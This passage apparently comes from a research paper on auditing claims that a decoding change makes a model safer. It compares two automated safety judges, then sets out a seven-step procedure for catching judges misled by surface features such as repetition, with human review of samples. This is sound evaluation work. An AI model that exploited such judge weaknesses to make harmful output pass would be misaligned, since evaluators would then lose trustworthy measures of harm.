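Agreement about the improvement was much lower. Llama Guard rated the original reply unsafe and the new one safe in 252 pairs. The second judge also rated 246 of these new replies safe, but it found a change from unsafe to safe in only 146 pairs, mainly because it rated many of the original replies safe. Both judges' ratings indicate a reduction in harm, but they differ considerably on its size.

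### An audit procedure, cheapest step first

The early steps below may be enough to reject a claim that a decoding change has made a model safer, but supporting such a claim requires people to read the model's answers.

1. Check the existing outputs and the scoring script. Count empty replies, replies cut off by the length limit, and verdicts that the script couldn't read, then apply the text-quality filters. In *SafeStart*, GPT-OSS gave no final answer in 3 of 1,416 replies with four specialised sub-networks active, but in 162 with only two.

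2. Measure the background variation. Score the same outputs again with the same judge, and run the old decoding setting a second time. A fall no larger than this variation needs no further explanation.

3. Run the altered-text tests. Remove repetition from the new outputs, add it to answers that people have already labelled harmful, and score both sets. This can cost very little: Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for 14 US cents.

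4. Score both settings with a second judge, preferably one from a different developer and with a different kind of rubric. Compare the two replies to each prompt, and set aside the passed answers that the second judge flags.

5. Have people read at least 100 randomly chosen passed answers from each setting, and preferably 200, in mixed order and without labels. They should also read some of the answers from step 4, but count these separately, because they are not a random sample.

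6. Have people read a random sample of flagged answers from each setting too, then estimate the true harm rates and an interval for the change. Decide beforehand what size of change would matter. In *SafeStart*, for example, a method counts as no worse than the original model if a 90 per cent interval for the paired change in measured harm stays below an increase of 3 points.

7. Send technical answers to specialists if ordinary readers can't tell whether the instructions would work. At about an hour and a half per answer, this is practical only for the cases that could change the conclusion.
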